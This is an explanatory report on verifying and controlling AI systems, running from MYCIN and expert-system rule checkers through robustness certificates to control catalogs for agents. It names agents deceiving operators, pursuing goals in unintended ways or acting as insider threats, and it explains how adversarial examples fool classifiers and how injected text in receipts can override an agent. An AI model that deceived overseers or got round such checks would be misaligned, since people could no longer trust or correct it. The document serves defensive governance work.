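The expenses office has the same difficulty. If a clerk had typed $500 instead of $50 throughout the rules, the checker would report the same conflicts, redundancy and gap. After fixing them, the office would have a consistent rule base that approved meals at ten times the intended limit. Software engineers use "verification" for checking a system against its stated requirements and "validation" for checking it against what users need. Preece quotes the engineer Barry Boehm, who described verification as "building the system right" and validation as "building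 the right system".

### Whether MYCIN gave good advice

MYCIN, an earlier Stanford expert system, advised doctors on which antibiotics to prescribe. Its developers had no agreed right answers to check its advice against, because specialists disagreed about treatment. They had already run one evaluation in which the judges knew which advice came from the program, and had found the results hard to interpret.

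Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) made a second attempt in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, using ten past cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose difficult and varied cases, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended a treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

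Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. The researchers had shuffled the prescriptions and put them in a standard format, and the specialists did not know that a computer had written any of them. For each case, each specialist first wrote a recommendation, then marked each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" | Cases in which most specialists accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable infection (of 10) |
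|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty members | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first with 52 favourable ratings out of 80, but the best faculty member received 50, and with only ten cases that difference means very little. MYCIN missed no infections in those ten cases, which, by the convention used for clean test runs, rules out only failure rates above about 26%. MYCIN seems to have prescribed about as well as the Stanford specialists on hard cases of one disease. Yu and colleagues also mention tests on several hundred other cases, but they still wanted studies in a working clinic.

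Judges rated even the top scorer "not acceptable" 35% of the time, partly because they disagreed with one another. In one case, four specialists prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did. The other four added a second drug and marked MYCIN's advice unacceptable. Checking MYCIN's rules for consistency could not have shown which group was right.

### The nuclear regulator's guidelines

In the 1990s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, paid for guidelines on checking expert systems. The contractor, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), delivered eight volumes in 1995. SAIC's *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* considered 153 methods that engineers already used on ordinary software, and matched them to 52 types of defect. It concluded that the methods also worked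 well for every component of an expert system except the knowledge base, which is the set of rules. The screens, the links to other equipment and the program that applies the rules were ordinary code, so engineers could test them with the existing methods. For the knowledge base they needed specially developed tools, such as rule checkers.

SAIC then sorted the methods into 16 packages. An engineer chose a package according to the stage of development, the component and how strict the checking had to be. SAIC based the strictness on the system's complexity and how reliable it needed to be. Organisations now choose a baseline from NIST's catalog in a similar way. The nuclear industry therefore had something close to a single catalog for expert systems, with an extra chapter for their rules.

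The contractors also tested the extra chapter with people. SAIC describes a three-day experiment in which 20 participants from utilities, the regulator and elsewhere searched for defects in two real nuclear expert systems. Half worked by hand and half had the output of checking tools. According to Preece, the researchers had planted the faults, and the groups with tools found almost twice as many as those working by hand, in 18% less time and with half as many false alarms. Participants with an existing tool found 59% of the planted faults, and those with the simulated output of a more advanced tool found 69%.

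Other experiments suggest that checking rules and running cases turn up different mistakes. In a University of Minnesota study of a 41-rule system, a simple rule checker found 38% of the faults that researchers had introduced when specifying the system. Test cases based on what the system was supposed to do found 75%. Preece warns that this system was small enough to test exhaustively and that the checker was basic. In a French study of a 207-rule system for diagnosing aerospace faults, three tools together found at least 61% of planted faults, but fewer than 29% of the detected faults were found by more than one tool. Preece concludes that engineers should combine methods, and that they know very little about how well any of them work.

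The nuclear guidelines used validation scenarios for the final check. These are realistic tests of the whole system in situations known to be difficult, such as the transients that a plant's safety analysis must cover (Mirsky, Hayes and Miller, 1995). One of the two systems helped operators choose emergency procedures during an abnormal event at a boiling water reactor. The scenarios apply equally to AI and conventional software because they test what the system does, however it works inside. When the contractors surveyed 39 earlier validations in the industry, they found no standard or regulation on how many scenarios to run or which types to use. They wrote their own selection rules but still needed an experienced nuclear engineer to make the final choice.

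An assessor could easily confirm that a utility had run a rule checker, dealt with every finding and tested the system on 20 scenarios, but the nuclear engineer had to judge whether those were the right 20. The expenses office is in a better position than the utility, because its policy is short and the finance department wrote it. An accountant could probably compare every rule with the policy in an afternoon.

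SAIC claimed that its guidelines also covered neural networks, reasoning that much of any AI system is conventional code. The code that runs a network is conventional, but the network's weights take the place of the knowledge base, the one component where conventional methods fell short, and they contain no rules to set out in a table.

### When examples replace the rules

The finance department can define a late claim as one more than 90 days old, but it has no comparable definition of a fraudulent claim. The closest thing to a specification is the set of labels that clerks put on past claims. If the clerks seldom investigated directors, the data will show directors as honest, and the classifier will probably learn to give them low fraud scores.

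Trained classifiers can also err when someone slightly changes an input, which surprised their designers. Two research groups discovered this independently in the early 2010s. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on one family of defences, that for a great many trained networks the change can be too small to see on a screen or hear through a loudspeaker. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples.

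Invisible changes to an image can add up and alter a classifier's decision. Suppose a classifier decides whether a scanned receipt is genuine from 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and accepts the receipt if the total is above zero. A forger whose receipt scores −0.5 brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every other pixel by the same amount. Each change raises the total by only 0.0001, but 10,000 of them raise it by 1, and the forgery passes. If the forger brightened or darkened each pixel by 0.01 at random, the changes would mostly cancel out, and the total would typically move by about 0.01.

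Adversarial examples are easy to compute, but Brau and colleagues note that people rarely encounter one by chance. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate such examples and train the classifier on them. This can make the classifier harder to fool, but it doesn't prove that nobody can find a better attack. Researchers later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

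### What a robustness certificate proves

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change to a particular input within a given distance, or radius, can alter the classifier's answer. For images, researchers usually measure this distance by squaring the change to each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a radius of 1.0 on this measure covers changing one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

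Their method works with any classifier. To use it on a scanned receipt, the office makes thousands of copies and adds random noise to every pixel of each one. The noise follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, with a standard deviation *σ* that the office chooses. The classifier labels every copy, and the office takes the most common label as the answer. Let *p* be the probability that a noisy copy gets that label. With two possible labels, the answer cannot change within the radius

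*R* = *σ* Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*),

where Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. The office can't calculate *p* exactly, so it uses a cautious lower estimate from the vote.

Suppose *σ* is 0.5 and the office is confident that at least 90% of noisy copies come out as "genuine". Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.90) is about 1.28, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. No forger can change the answer by altering 1,000 pixels by 5 steps each, in any pattern. If the share were 99%, the radius would be about 1.16.

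Cohen and colleagues based their proof on the worst classifier that could have produced the 90% vote. If a forger moves the image by a distance *d*, the classifier that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its share of "genuine" votes falls to Φ(1.28 − *d*/*σ*), which reaches 50% when *d* is 0.64. Any other classifier with the same original vote keeps at least as large a share. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it also works for very large networks.

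Researchers measure progress by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. The table gives results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The last three rows come from a comparison in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025). *Dual Randomized Smoothing* presents a way to choose the amount of noise separately for each image.

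| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 (best noise level for each radius) | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Fixed noise, *σ* = 0.5, with a modern denoising model | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Earlier method that varies the noise by image | 55.8% | 41.0% | 25.2% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

In six years, the best result at radius 1.0 rose from 37% to about 52%, but the classifier still gets nearly half the images wrong or cannot certify them. The 0% comes from the method's arithmetic. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the office can be 99.9% confident only that *p* is at least 0.9993, so the largest radius it can certify is 3.2*σ*, or 1.6. To certify larger radii, the office must add more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate.

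The voting also takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images, with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each, takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. The method is probably practical for an office with 1,000 receipts a month, but it is too slow for a payment network that has to answer in a fraction of a second.

Another approach needs less computation. The network is built so that a change to its input can never cause a larger change in its output. If such a network gives "genuine" a score of 3.1 and "forged" a score of 2.4, the office divides the difference, 0.7, by √2 and has a certified radius of about 0.49 after running the network once. This guarantee is certain because it involves no sampling. Earlier networks of this type mostly had 32 million parameters or fewer. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built versions with one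 to two billion, which improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over the earlier networks. They had to avoid attention, the central component of today's language models, because nobody has a straightforward way to limit how much it magnifies a change.

### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate shows that a classifier's answer is stable, but a stable answer can be wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that if a classifier confidently accepts a forged receipt, the certificate guarantees that it will also accept every slightly altered version. Certifying that the answer was correct would require knowing whether each receipt was genuine when the classifier ran, which would make the classifier unnecessary.

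Forgers also don't have to make small changes. Adding a zero to a printed total might turn 200 pixels from white to black. That is a distance of about 14 by the usual measure, more than 20 times the 0.64 in the worked example. The certificate doesn't cover that forgery, and it shouldn't, because a receipt for $400 is different from one for $40.

Distance is even harder to define for the office's fraud classifier, whose input is a row of numbers. Someone has to decide how many dollars equal a difference of one day of the week. A certificate for one measure of distance also doesn't apply to another. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests a certified classifier of network traffic against attacks that limit the change to each feature separately, while the certificate limits the combined change. If an attacker may change each of 100 features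 by 0.05, the combined change can reach 0.5. The classifier held up well, but according to the paper this is only a consistency check and does not prove that the certificate covers such attacks.

The idea of a small change barely applies to text, because a few words can reverse the meaning. "Pay this claim" and "Do not pay this claim" differ by two words, so a guarantee that a model treats them alike would be a defect.

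The fraud classifier's owners therefore have a precise guarantee about a property that matters little to them. They mainly want the classifier to flag fraudulent claims, and no formal specification defines what a fraudulent claim looks like. They have to measure how well it flags them using labelled cases, much as MYCIN's developers did.

### How banks and device makers manage classifiers

Regulated industries relied on measurement to check such models. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise American banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to have people independent of a model's developers validate it. The validators were to examine whether the design suited its purpose, monitor the model in use, and compare its outputs with what later happened. For a credit model, that comparison means checking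 how many borrowers it scored as safe later defaulted.

The expenses office could do the same for its fraud score by setting aside 1,000 past claims, 20 of them fraudulent, and keeping them out of training. A model may score a claim correctly only because it saw that claim in training. Before running the test, the finance manager decides that the model must catch at least 14 of the 20 fraudulent claims while flagging no more than 40 honest ones. If it catches 15 and flags 30 honest claims, it passes. An assessor can check that the criteria are dated before the test, confirm that nobody used the held-back claims in training, and rerun the test to compare the results.

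The office then has to watch for drift, a change in the claims or in the behaviour behind them that makes the old test results out of date. Suppose the model normally flags 4% of claims, and one month it flags 9%. Staff may be cheating more, or the company may have opened an office in an expensive city. The clerks can find out by investigating the flagged claims, but to learn about fraud the model has missed, they also need to investigate a random sample of the claims it passed.

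Retraining presents a different problem for medical devices, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device based on evidence about a particular version. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA explained how a manufacturer can have a predetermined change control plan authorised along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain a chest X-ray classifier on images from a new scanner and release the new version only if it detects at least as many tumours as the current one on a fixed test set. If the company follows the plan, it can release that version without a new submission. It can't use the plan to give the device a different medical purpose.

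A control catalog can cover nearly all of this. An assessor can examine the purpose, the metric, the threshold and the test data, and the comparison with later outcomes gives evidence about the model's behaviour that a check of access rights cannot. This evidence is statistical and depends on honest labelling, but it seems good for a fraud score or an X-ray reader, at least where nobody is trying hard to fool the model.

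Counting errors works for expert systems and classifiers because each output is a label or a number that someone can later compare with a fact. The 2011 banking guidance required a quantitative output in its definition of a model. When organisations moved from rules to training, they lost their written specification, but they could still count errors because the set of possible outputs remained fixed. With agents, the set of possible outputs is no longer fixed either. An office that uses an agent to make payments can count how often the agent pays the wrong amount, but it has no correct answers to compare with the emails the agent writes or the order in which it takes its steps.

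MYCIN's evaluators faced a similar problem, since a course of treatment has no single correct answer either. Yu and colleagues suggested that their blinded panel might serve for other programs whose decisions have no clear right or wrong, and the office could use one to rate its agent's emails. But the panel needed eight specialists and 800 ratings to judge ten cases, and the agent may write to a hundred employees in a week. MYCIN's developers also had a companion program, described by Suwa and colleagues, that let an expert trace a bad conclusion to the rules behind it and correct them, but the office has no such way to trace a badly judged email.

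## What the catalogs ask of each kind of system

Anyone who adapts a control catalog to AI has to decide whether agents need new controls or only new explanations of the old ones. NIST has so far relied almost entirely on new explanations and has published very little about agents. Singapore's government has gone further by writing controls on how well a system's output must perform. Both sets of controls apply much better to an agent's permissions than to its emails.

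### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST proposed its AI overlays in a concept paper in August 2025. It planned to cover five use cases: generative AI used as an assistant, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents working together, and the work of AI developers. NIST reasons that an AI system's security is closely tied to that of the computers and networks it runs on, so organisations can start from the controls they already have. The overlays would be voluntary, and would identify the most critical controls for each kind of AI and explain how to apply them.

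NIST (2026) followed in January with an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay for a workshop. In it, NIST assumes that an organisation has already implemented the whole moderate baseline, though it asked reviewers whether that was right. The outline also describes a planned series of five reports. NISTIR 8605 would explain the method, and 8605A to 8605D would cover predictive AI, generative AI, developers and agents, in that order. NIST meant to publish drafts of 8605 and 8605A by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June, and to finish all five reports in 2027 if it had the resources.

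In September 2026 an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so on 20 October NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS. It did not change its earlier documents. On that date the project page had only the concept paper and the January outline, with no public draft of any of the five reports. An office that wants an official overlay for its expenses agent can therefore find only a planned title and a short description of what NIST means by an agent.

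NIST has made more progress with its list of attacks, which it uses to build the overlays. According to the outline, NIST starts from the attacks in its 2025 taxonomy and finds the SP 800-53 controls that would mitigate them. It then works out which of those controls the organisation should already have, and tailors the controls to the use case. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft of a new taxonomy that concentrates on attacks against agents, with comments open until 18 December. NIST now has much of the material it needs for an agent overlay.

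But a method that starts from attacks is likely to miss failures that involve no attacker, such as an expenses agent that accepts illegible receipts when the queue is long. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST published in October with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, does cover such failures. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits without being told to by the operator or an attacker. The ten voluntary practices include monitoring for unexpected activity and checking containment before restarting an agent. The three agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and linked them to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework. They say that anything new comes mainly from the agents' autonomy and hacking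 ability.

### What changes in a control's text

An overlay can change a control's requirement, the values that fill its blanks, or the discussion that explains it. In the January outline's 11 sample entries, NIST rewrote the discussion in all 11 and suggested a value for a blank in one (RA-5, on scanning for vulnerabilities), but did not change any requirements. An assessor would hold a fraud classifier to the same written requirements as a payroll program, with more advice on what they cover.

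The overlay would still add work, because six of its 11 entries are enhancements that the moderate baseline leaves out. One of them, SA-15(1), covers quality metrics for developers, and NIST adds that nobody should expect to deploy a model that fails the organisation's own metrics. The finished overlay could look quite different, because NIST also lists nearly 50 more candidates without tailoring them and asked reviewers whether AI needs controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

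NIST says explicitly that AC-6, the least privilege control, applies to "non-human identities", including services and AI agents. It suggests that training pipelines, the services that run a model and the programs that monitor it each have their own account. If the expenses agent shares a login with the payroll program, for example, nobody can give the agent less access than payroll needs, or tell from the log which of them made a payment.

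NIST goes further in its new discussion of CM-4, which covers the analysis of changes before anyone makes them. It asks organisations to include model behaviour in that analysis, warning that a minor configuration change could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour by introducing bias or making its outputs less accurate. For example, if the expenses office updates a software library and the new version treats a blank "number of previous claims" as zero instead of as missing, every new employee's fraud score may change, even though permissions and the model's weights stay the same. The office can check for this by rerunning the model on its 1,000 held-back claims.

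The catalog therefore now addresses behaviour, but only in the discussion. CM-4 requires the office to determine the security and privacy impact of a change, and the assessor judges the office's work against that requirement. An office could competently analyse access rights and data flows, never rerun the held-back claims, and still fairly argue that it had satisfied CM-4.

None of the five use cases fits the expenses office's rule base. NIST describes predictive AI as using statistics and machine learning to analyse historical data, and the three expense rules use neither. They also don't generate content or choose their own steps. The office would presumably treat the rule base as ordinary software and apply the moderate baseline without an overlay. This approach is mostly reasonable, since the nuclear industry's contractors found that conventional methods worked for every part of an expert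 system except its rules. But no control in the baseline specifically requires a check for conflicting rules. An assessor who knew about rule checkers would have to ask for one under the general heading of developer testing.

### One list, profiles or separate lists

NIST's numbering has spread well beyond US agencies. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, for instance, uses the same numbers and names for its controls on input validation, output filtering and fail-safe procedures. Several organisations have adapted SP 800-53 or a close relative to AI without waiting for NIST. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, links known attacks on AI to SP 800-53 controls in its SAFE-AI framework. The US Defense Department has done similar work with the related catalog for national security systems. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes the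 department's guide, which tells staff to destroy model weights and training data securely when they retire a system. Of the threats to groups of agents that the paper considers, the guide scores highest on attacks against the servers and software containers the agents run on, where older control families already overlap.

Other bodies wrote a single list for AI in general. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix has 243 control objectives in 18 subject areas. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, has 38 controls in an annex, and the organisation must justify any it omits. Many of the ISO controls concern policies, responsibilities and records, which an organisation can have in good order regardless of how its agents behave. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for comparing audit frameworks, concludes that ISO/IEC 42001 allows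 only a partial assessment of an agent, and that the auditor should add a list written for agents, such as AIUC-1.

A compromise is to keep one list and sort systems into groups that use different parts of it. The Secure Controls Framework, a large list that organisations use to satisfy several laws and standards together, sorts AI systems into classes to decide which controls apply. The OCC (2026), the US bank regulator that helped write the 2011 guidance on model risk, similarly published one illustrative set of controls, with risk tiers, for uses ranging from credit decisions to agents.

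Singapore's catalog for government systems is the most informative of these, because it has specific controls on output. GovTech's *About Control Catalog* describes a central pool of controls with eight profiles, such as low-risk cloud systems, high-impact digital services and generative AI. A control may be compulsory in one profile and advisory in another. GovTech's *Generative AI* lists 14 controls for generative systems. It has no separate profile for agents, but under GA-15, an agency whose application can take consequential actions must add safeguards in proportion to how widespread, severe and hard to reverse the effects could be. Under GA-23, an agentic application normally also needs a review by a central AI group before deployment.

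Three further controls, GA-18 to GA-20, concern accuracy, safety and quality. The agency defines a standard for each, tests the application's output and actions against it, and repeats the tests whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. GovTech lists "alignment with user intent" as a possible measure of quality. These controls come closer than anything in NIST's outline to testing whether an agent does its job.

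However, the agency sets its own pass mark. Suppose the expenses office decides that 95% of payments must be correct, tests 200 claims and gets 192 right, or 96%. An assessor can confirm all of that, but the catalog gives no basis for deciding whether 95% is good enough or whether the 200 claims resemble next month's. GA-16 requires the agency to ensure that content from the live web "cannot be interpreted or executed as instructions". GovTech recommends filtering the content, marking where it begins and ends, and instructing the model to use it only as reference material. Each of these measures probably helps, but none rules out prompt injection, so in practice an assessor can check that the filter is installed but can't confirm that the requirement is met.

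### Eight controls in the expenses office

For a closer comparison, the table goes through eight controls from SP 800-53 one at a time. "Same" means an assessor could use much the same test as for ordinary business software. "Changed" means the office must cover new items or gather a new kind of evidence, but the assessor can still reach a clear finding. "Nothing definite" means nobody has stated an expected result to test against.

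| Control | Expert system | Classifier | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Same | Same | Same: attempt a forbidden payment with the agent's login |
| AU-2, event logging | Same: log which rule applied | Changed: log the inputs, score and model version | Changed: log all the text the model read, and every tool call and result |
| CM-2, baseline configuration | Same: a dated copy of the rules | Changed: add the weights, data preparation and threshold | Changed: add the model version, instructions, tools and stored notes |
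| CM-4, impact analyses | Same: rerun the rule checker | Changed: rerun the held-back claims | Changed for payments, which have correct amounts; nothing definite for emails |
| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | Same | Changed: also test slightly altered inputs | Same for the surrounding software; nothing definite for wordings that mislead the model |
| SI-10, input validation | Same: real dates, positive amounts | Same: every number within its range | Same for file types and sizes; nothing definite for what a document means |
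| SI-15, output filtering | Same: approve, refuse or refer | Same: a score from 0 to 1 | Same for the format of a payment request; nothing definite for emails |
| SI-17, fail-safe procedures | Same: refer the claim if no rule applies | Same: send claims to a clerk if the model is down | Same for crashes; nothing definite for a wrong payment that raises no error |

An assessor can reach a finding for the classifier in every row, though several rows need extra work. For the agent, the difficulty is mostly in the SI family of controls, which covers the integrity of a system's information.

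SI-15 is the clearest case. Cloudaware's *SI-15 Information Output Filtering*, which copies NIST's wording, requires the organisation to check that a program's output is "consistent with the expected content". Older Canadian guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SI-15 Information Output Filtering*, explains the control with SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and a page that should show one customer's order shows everybody's. A filter can catch this because the page should contain exactly one order. The expenses agent's emails have no comparable expected content. A filter could block any email that contains a bank account number, but if an email gave an employee the wrong deadline, the filter would have nothing to check it against.

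The office could make SI-15 testable again by restricting the agent. If the agent may send only emails based on five templates, with blanks for a name, a date and an amount, the office can define the expected content in advance and a simple program can check each email against it. The agent would lose much of the flexibility that made it worth buying, though perhaps not all, since it could still read untidy receipts and choose among the templates.

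Two enhancements of SI-10, which NIST calls "Predictable Behavior" and "Injection Prevention", are hard to apply to language models. Programmers usually prevent injection in databases by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats a customer's surname as a command. Language models have no separate channel for data. For predictable behaviour, the organisation verifies that a system responds to invalid input in a documented way. It can verify this for a rule base, which rejects a form with letters in the amount box every time. The office can write down how its agent should respond to a receipt with hidden instructions, but it can't verify that the agent will always respond that way.

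Under SI-17, the organisation lists possible failures and a procedure for each, according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 SI-17*. The expenses office could stop all payments whenever the monitor is unreachable, and an assessor could test this by disconnecting the monitor. The office could also list the agent misreading the travel policy as a failure, but nothing in the system signals when that happens.

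Logging is a more hopeful case because the obstacle seems to be neglect. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a standard inventory of an agent's tools, permissions and safeguards, and scores a collection of agents on how well someone could audit them. Coding agents scored highest, averaging 34.6 out of 100, and agents that answer questions from retrieved documents scored lowest, averaging 21.0. Many of the agents had considerable authority but not enough logging for an investigator to reconstruct an incident reliably. AU-2 already covers logging, and an office that took it seriously could fix most of the problem without a new catalog.

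### Whether one catalog with overlays is enough

In arguing for a single catalog, NIST writes that organisations can apply its risk management process to any type of information system without modification. That seems true of the process, in which an organisation selects, installs and checks controls. It is less true of the controls themselves, because NIST needs overlays to adapt them.

Patil searched SP 800-53 for controls relevant to one agent passing a task to another, and found 20, in nine families. He interprets AC-2, on account management, as a registry that tracks each agent from creation to retirement, and AC-5, on separation of duties, as a rule that high-impact operations need at least two agents. Old controls can clearly have a sensible meaning for agents. But the mapping can't be used to find what the catalog lacks, because Patil started from the catalog's own entries. When he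 compared his design with a separate list of agent risks from the security organisation OWASP, he counted the hijacking of an agent's goals as only partly covered, because reworded attacks can get past his intent check.

Critics, by contrast, think that frameworks built around conventional testing cannot work for agents. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared 11 official and commercial definitions of agentic AI and called NIST's AI Risk Management Framework "structurally inadequate" for auditing agents. That framework, a general guide to managing AI risk published in 2023 and separate from SP 800-53, relies heavily on testing and evaluation. Osmond and Jego argue that such testing compares a fixed output with a known correct answer, so it cannot reliably validate an agent that makes up a new sequence of steps each time.

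The argument is sound for emails but too strong for payments. A tester can check an agent's results without predicting its steps. The office can give the agent 300 practice claims with a dummy bank account, let it process them by any steps, and compare the final payments with the correct amounts. The result is a statistical estimate, like a classifier's test score.

Osmond and Jego's proposed remedy is also much closer to a control catalog than their criticism suggests. They want regulators to examine the engineering decisions around an agent rather than whether it "reasons": which tools it can call, what data it can reach, and how well the developer has isolated it. AC-6 and its neighbouring controls cover these decisions. Osmond and Jego also point out that a deployed agent's "memory" is usually stored text that a program feeds back to an unchanged model, which is a good reason to include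 the notes store in the baseline configuration under CM-2.

However, they overstate the limits on an agent by describing it as strictly bound by its instructions and permissions. Permissions bind an agent if a monitor enforces them, but a forged receipt can override its instructions.

Another complaint is that the frameworks are too old. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, every binding framework it examined was finished before agents emerged or while they were emerging. Such documents take years to negotiate, and agents became a common way to use AI in about 18 months. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework provides a vocabulary for risk but no specific instructions for agents. Age is not always a problem, since AC-6 already covered programs as well as people and needed little revision. An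 overlay can supply missing guidance. NIST could usefully tell organisations to log everything an agent reads, or to treat a new system prompt as a configuration change.

An overlay cannot supply the expected content of an email that an agent has not yet written. A new catalog written only for agents would have the same problem, as Singapore's controls on quality illustrate. The choice between one catalog and several therefore seems less important than either side suggests. An office with good overlays for SP 800-53 would test much the same things as one with a good agent catalog, and both would have the same gaps in the SI rows.

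### Whether agents can be managed like staff

The most persuasive reply to worries about those gaps is that organisations already accept them in their employees, whose dispositions nobody can verify either. SP 800-53 has controls for separating duties, screening people before they get access, and disciplining those who break the rules. Two enhancements of its monitoring control, SI-4, cover privileged users and people on probation. A company that hires a payments clerk, for example, checks her references, lets her enter payments but not approve them, and reviews her work more closely for the first few months.

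RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary by the security specialists Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer, makes a version of this argument. They define an insider as a person who abuses legitimate access, and note that "person" can be replaced with "entity". They think the same three groups of measures apply to human and AI insiders: checks before granting trust, monitoring afterwards, and sound governance to support both. But they also expect AI insiders to be harder to detect, and concede that many personnel security practices have little solid evidence behind them. This weakens the precedent, because it is unclear how well these measures work on people.

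In some respects an agent is easier to manage than a clerk. The office can test an agent on 3,000 practice claims before it handles any money. The office could learn a good deal more from this screening than from a clerk's two references and an interview, at least about ordinary claims, but would have to repeat it after every change of model. The office can also record every word the agent reads and writes, withdraw its access in a second, and restore an earlier version.

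The comparison is weakest for separation of duties, because agents are often copies of one another. Suppose a well-made forged receipt has a 1% chance of getting past any one checker. If two checkers make mistakes independently, the chance that it gets past both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If they are copies of the same model, and the second accepts 90% of the forgeries that fooled the first, the chance is 0.01 × 0.9, or 90 in 10,000. The second copy removes only a tenth of the risk, although an assessor would find two approvals on every payment. Patil's reading of AC-5 as two agents for high-impact operations would also need to require that the two be unlikely to fail on the same inputs. A human approver or a fixed rule would probably meet that condition better than another copy.

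Deliberate misconduct raises the same issue on a larger scale. The *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026), a Google DeepMind plan for guarding against its own AI systems, estimates that fewer than 0.1% of human employees are insider threats, but warns that nearly all of a company's deployed agents could be. That would weaken any control that relies on several parties.

Periodic reviews are also less useful when a system works quickly. If the manager checks payments every Friday, a clerk who misunderstands the travel policy will handle about 250 claims between checks. An agent could work through the month's 1,000 claims in an afternoon and make the same mistake in each. A weekly review might satisfy the same control in both cases, but for the agent the office would need a limit that takes effect during the afternoon, such as a daily cap on payments.

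Finally, people have reasons to behave that agents may lack. A clerk who steals risks her job, her reputation and a criminal record, and these risks deter theft even when nobody is watching. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) concludes that such penalties are very difficult to apply to AI agents, partly because they do not necessarily have human interests or motives. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law will need some way to hold agents themselves accountable, because an economy with billions of them will be hard to govern through their owners alone. It also accepts that pressure on owners will often be useful, and an office can already rely on that. A finance director who has to answer for every wrong payment has good reason to keep the agent's limit at $500 and require a human to approve anything larger, but neither measure makes the agent less likely to accept a forged receipt for $480.

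## Agent-security guidance sorted by what an assessor can verify

NIST's overlay for agents is still only a title, but in May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published official advice for organisations that use agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It is guidance rather than a catalog, so its recommendations have no numbers, no blanks to fill in and no assessment procedures. An assessor can still ask what evidence would show that each recommendation works. A ten-minute test would provide that evidence for some recommendations, but nobody knows how to get it for others.

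### Five kinds of risk and one admission

The agencies divide the risks of agents into five categories:

- privilege risks, where an agent has more access than its job needs, or an attacker steals the keys it uses to identify itself
- design and configuration risks, such as an unvetted outside component, or a permission check that runs only when the system starts
- behaviour risks, where an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, deceives its operators or follows an attacker's instructions
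- structural risks, where agents and tools depend on each other so closely that one fault spreads, for instance when one agent accepts figures that another has made up
- accountability risks, where investigators cannot work out which agent or decision caused an outcome

The agencies want organisations to manage these risks within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems are IT systems, which run on ordinary hardware, software and networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. Principles such as least privilege and continuous monitoring therefore still apply. NIST makes a similar case for using SP 800-53.

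Near the end of the guide, however, the agencies concede that current evaluations of agents may give different results when the wording or scenario changes, and that they only partly capture real conditions. They say these gaps make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". An organisation can accept both points, since it can use a framework to assign responsibilities and require controls even if no one can predict what an agent will do, but it can't treat a completed checklist as proof that the agent is safe.

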